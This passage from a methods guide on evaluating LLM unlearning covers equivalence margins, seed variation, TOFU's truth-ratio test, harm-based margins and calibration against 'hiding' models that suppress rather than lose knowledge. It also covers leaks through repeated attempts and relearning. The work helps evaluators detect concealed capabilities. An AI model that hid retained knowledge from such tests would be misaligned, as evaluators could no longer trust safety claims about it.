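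Testers can pair answers only if they record which question each answer belongs to. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, kept the results for 5,000 individual problems but did not link them across conditions. It therefore had to base its equivalence test on the averages of three runs.

These intervals account only for the choice of questions. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training, would also change the scores. Suppose each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. With one run of each model, the paired interval for 1,273 questions widens from 7.5–12.5 to about 1–19 points. More questions would hardly help, because the variation between runs alone contributes about 8 points on either side. Averaging five runs of each model narrows the interval to about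 5.5–14.5 if the 3-point figure is known from earlier runs. Estimating that figure from the same five runs should make the interval wider.

*Learned but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that predict where people look in a picture, shows how to include variation from both training runs and test images in an interval. It draws random samples of its ten runs and its test images 20,000 times, recalculates the difference each time, and takes the interval from the results. With only a few runs, this method gives little information about how much other runs would vary. Zhou had three runs and considers that too few for an interval covering training runs in general.

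Which runs to repeat depends on the claim. A developer with one finished model can repeat the fine-tuning and, if they can afford it, the training of the reference. Someone who claims that an unlearning method works in general has to repeat the unlearning as well.

### Setting the margin

A margin can be so narrow that no model could meet it. Besides measuring savings, Zhou had planned to find a point where models that had learned a fact behaved equivalently to models that had not, and to compare them there. One condition for equivalence was that the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are identical, should be below 0.03. The distance never fell below about 0.042, and Zhou at first thought the training had failed. But models with identical histories and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would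 have failed the condition.

More runs would not solve this problem, because a distance is never negative and so does not average out to zero. The margin for a distance therefore has to be larger than the distance between models that differ only by seed. A difference between two scores, however, can be positive or negative, so its average over many runs can be much smaller than the variation between single runs. Habbati and colleagues set a margin of 5 points because recovery on CIFAR-10 varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds. That is reasonable for comparing single runs, but a tester who averages enough runs can use a narrower margin.

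Zhou points out that variation between seeds gives only a minimum for the margin and does not show how large a difference can be and still be negligible. Testers also have to fix the prompts in advance, because rewording them changed a single model's answers by an average distance of 0.191, far more than changing the seed did.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance between reference models as the target. It measures distance by comparing the probability each model assigns to the other's outputs. For images in the style of Monet, two reference models trained with different seeds were 0.27 apart. The original model was 84.4 from its reference, and all four unlearning methods increased that distance, to between 172 and 335. This is strong evidence against the retraining claim. However, a model that avoids any recognisable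 style is also far from a reference that confidently produces the wrong one, so the increase isn't evidence that the unlearned models could still imitate Monet.

For a developer worried about misuse, it makes more sense to base the margin on how much of the capability could safely remain. The tester can measure the original model and the reference before looking at the unlearned model. If the original scores 66% and the reference 40% after the fine-tuning, a margin of 5 points lets the unlearned model keep about 19% of the original's advantage. *Learned but Not Read* similarly set its margin at 20% of a known improvement.

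Repeating the test with other margins is also worthwhile, because the choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text through their components. Half of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and checked its results at 3 and 7.

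The same study included a deliberately different design to check that the test could detect a real difference. Its 90% interval ran from 0.025 to 0.041, excluding zero. The study also reports results for a margin of 0.05, which is too wide because even the design known to be different would have counted as equivalent.

A tester who did not set a margin in advance can still report which differences the data rule out, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does. If two models each score 40% on 157 unpaired questions, the tester can say that they probably differ by less than 11 points. Calling them equivalent within 11 points would wrongly suggest that someone had judged a difference of that size acceptable.

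### TOFU's comparison of distributions

For each question about a fictitious author, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, calculate a *truth ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

Maini and colleagues adjust each probability for the length of the answer, then use a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models. The test statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of one model's ratios and 40% of the other's are below 0.8, the gap at that point is 0.2. Maini and colleagues take a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting. Others have turned this into a fixed cutoff. *DP2Unlearning* (2025), for example, treats any p-value of at least 0.05 as good forgetting.

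For $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

TOFU has forget sets of three sizes, with 20 questions for each author. The table applies the formula to them.

| Authors in the forget set | Questions | p-value if the gap is 0.2 | Smallest gap that gives p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

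The same mismatch with the retrained model looks like good forgetting when the test uses 40 questions and like complete failure when it uses 400. Even the 40 questions provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would, because they concern only two authors and their answers are related. To show equivalence, a tester would have to set a margin for $D$ and show that the upper confidence limit for $D$ is below it.

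A low p-value is still informative. Maini and colleagues correctly concluded that the four unlearning methods they tested had failed, because all four had p-values below 0.05 even on the 40-question set.

*CLEAR* (2024), a related benchmark that includes images, found that the p-value sometimes missed real differences and replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance measures the size of a mismatch better, but it also needs a margin.

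The result also depends on whether the tester uses the original wording of the correct answer or a paraphrase. Cho and colleagues tested a model that had supposedly unlearned two authors. With paraphrased answers, the p-value was many orders of magnitude higher than before unlearning, though still far below 0.05. It was much lower when they used the original wording, and the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word.

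Matching the reference on one measure does not mean matching it on others. Khan and colleagues examined 170 unlearned models that still worked normally. Unlearning brought 132 of them closer to the retrained model's scores, but moved the activations of 159 further from the retrained model's.

### Margins set by harm

An average weights every question equally. On a test of 1,273 questions, a margin of 5 percentage points allows about 64 extra correct answers. These may not matter much if they are scattered across background virology, but they could matter a great deal if they cover the steps that are hardest to find in published sources. Experts should therefore choose the critical questions before the test and set a separate, stricter margin for them.

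Written answers are best for these questions, because a model without the knowledge will rarely produce a correct one by chance. If a model fails all $n$ questions, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Fifty failures out of 50 therefore rule out only success rates above about 6%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 questions.

Someone trying to misuse a model can also ask the same question repeatedly. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, 200 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. A test that asks each question once would probably miss that answer.

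In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the personal details of 100 invented people from unlearned models and counted how many people had details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. This count also needs a reference, because a model that never saw someone's email address might guess it from the person's name within 200 attempts.

### Calibrating the test on known cases

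Before relying on a test, the tester should run the complete procedure, including the fine-tuning and the margin, on models whose state is known. Some should be hiding the knowledge, and others should never have had it. This gives two error rates:

$$\text{false absence rate} = \frac{\text{hiding models that the test declares ignorant}}{\text{all hiding models}}$$

$$\text{false presence rate} = \frac{\text{ignorant models that the test declares knowledgeable}}{\text{all ignorant models}}$$

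The tester should report undecided results separately, because a test that never reaches a conclusion would have a perfect score on both error rates. The number of models tested also matters, because a test that makes no errors on 30 models that hide the capability could still have an actual false absence rate of nearly 10%.

*OpenUnlearning* provides 30 small models trained on a set of TOFU facts and 30 trained without them. It measures how often a metric scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge higher than one without it. The truth ratio did so 95% of the time, but ROUGE, which counts words shared with the correct answer, did so only 79% of the time. *OpenUnlearning* then sets each metric's threshold where it classifies the most models correctly. This treats two errors as equally serious: judging knowledge absent when it is present, and judging it present when it is absent. A developer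 about to publish a model's weights should choose a threshold that makes the first error less often, even if it makes the second more often.

The best result so far on models of this kind comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They insert the unlearned model's activations into the original model and measure how much less probable the correct answer becomes, compared with inserting the reference model's activations. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference. The metric ranked the two kinds of model correctly 97.1% of the time.

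Models of 1 billion parameters trained without 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set scored 0.00, 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. These results are useful for setting a margin because they show how a given score relates to the share of the forget set missing from training.

In both studies, however, the models with the knowledge had learned it, and nobody had tried to suppress it. A metric can separate these models from ignorant ones and still miss suppressed knowledge. The truth ratio separated the two groups well, but it scored only 0.43 out of 1 on a check of whether the models it classified as unlearned also relearned as slowly as the retrained model. Calibration therefore needs models like Deeb and Roger's, in which the knowledge is in one half of the network and the suppression is in the other.

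LACUNA can supply part of what is needed. Boglioni and colleagues further trained two open models, of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on general text and the profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Within that part of the network, training on a group's profiles could change only that group's weights. They kept only the facts the models could recall, so a tester knows both that a fact is present and which weights learned it.

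They used these models to compare SimNPO, a variant of NPO, with a method that was given the locations of the weights holding the forgotten facts. SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well. But when one weight held forgotten facts and another did not, a score based on SimNPO's changes identified the right one only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 91.5% for the method given the locations. After further training on other people's profiles, the SimNPO models also leaked more of the forgotten addresses.

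A tester could use LACUNA to make a hiding model by freezing the weights that hold the facts and training the rest of the network to suppress those facts. LACUNA does not include a matching model that never saw the profiles, so the tester would have to train one on the same text without them. Error rates for personal details may differ from those for hazardous biology, so the tester should report which kind of knowledge the calibration used.

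### A reporting template

The example in the template is invented and uses the scores from the earlier calculations.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the model is supposed to lack, and under what conditions | After 500 steps of fine-tuning on harmless biology text, the model answers hazardous-biology questions no better than a model that never learned the subject |
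| Floor | The score of a model without the knowledge before fine-tuning, with the question format and scoring rule | 31% by likeliest letter, with the options rotated |
| Replacement value and averaging inputs | For each ablation or steering test, the value used and the inputs behind it | Mean over 1,000 harmless biology questions in the same format |
| Reference | How its training differed, and how many versions there are | One model of the same design, trained on filtered data |
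| Fine-tuning budget | Data, steps, settings and number of runs | 500 steps, five runs per model, identical settings |
| Margin | Its size, the reason for it and when the tester fixed it, with any stricter margin for critical questions | 5 points, or 19% of the original's advantage, fixed before testing the unlearned model; no correct written answers to 50 critical questions |
| Controls | Error rates on known cases, and changes in general ability | 2 of 30 hiding models declared ignorant; 1 of 30 ignorant models declared knowledgeable; none undecided; general examination score unchanged |
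| Result | All scores, the interval, the conclusion and what the interval leaves out | Original 66%, unlearned 50%, reference 40%. Difference of 10 points, 95% interval 5.5 to 14.5: present beyond the margin. Also present at 3 points, undecided at 7. One critical question answered correctly. Variation between reference models not included |
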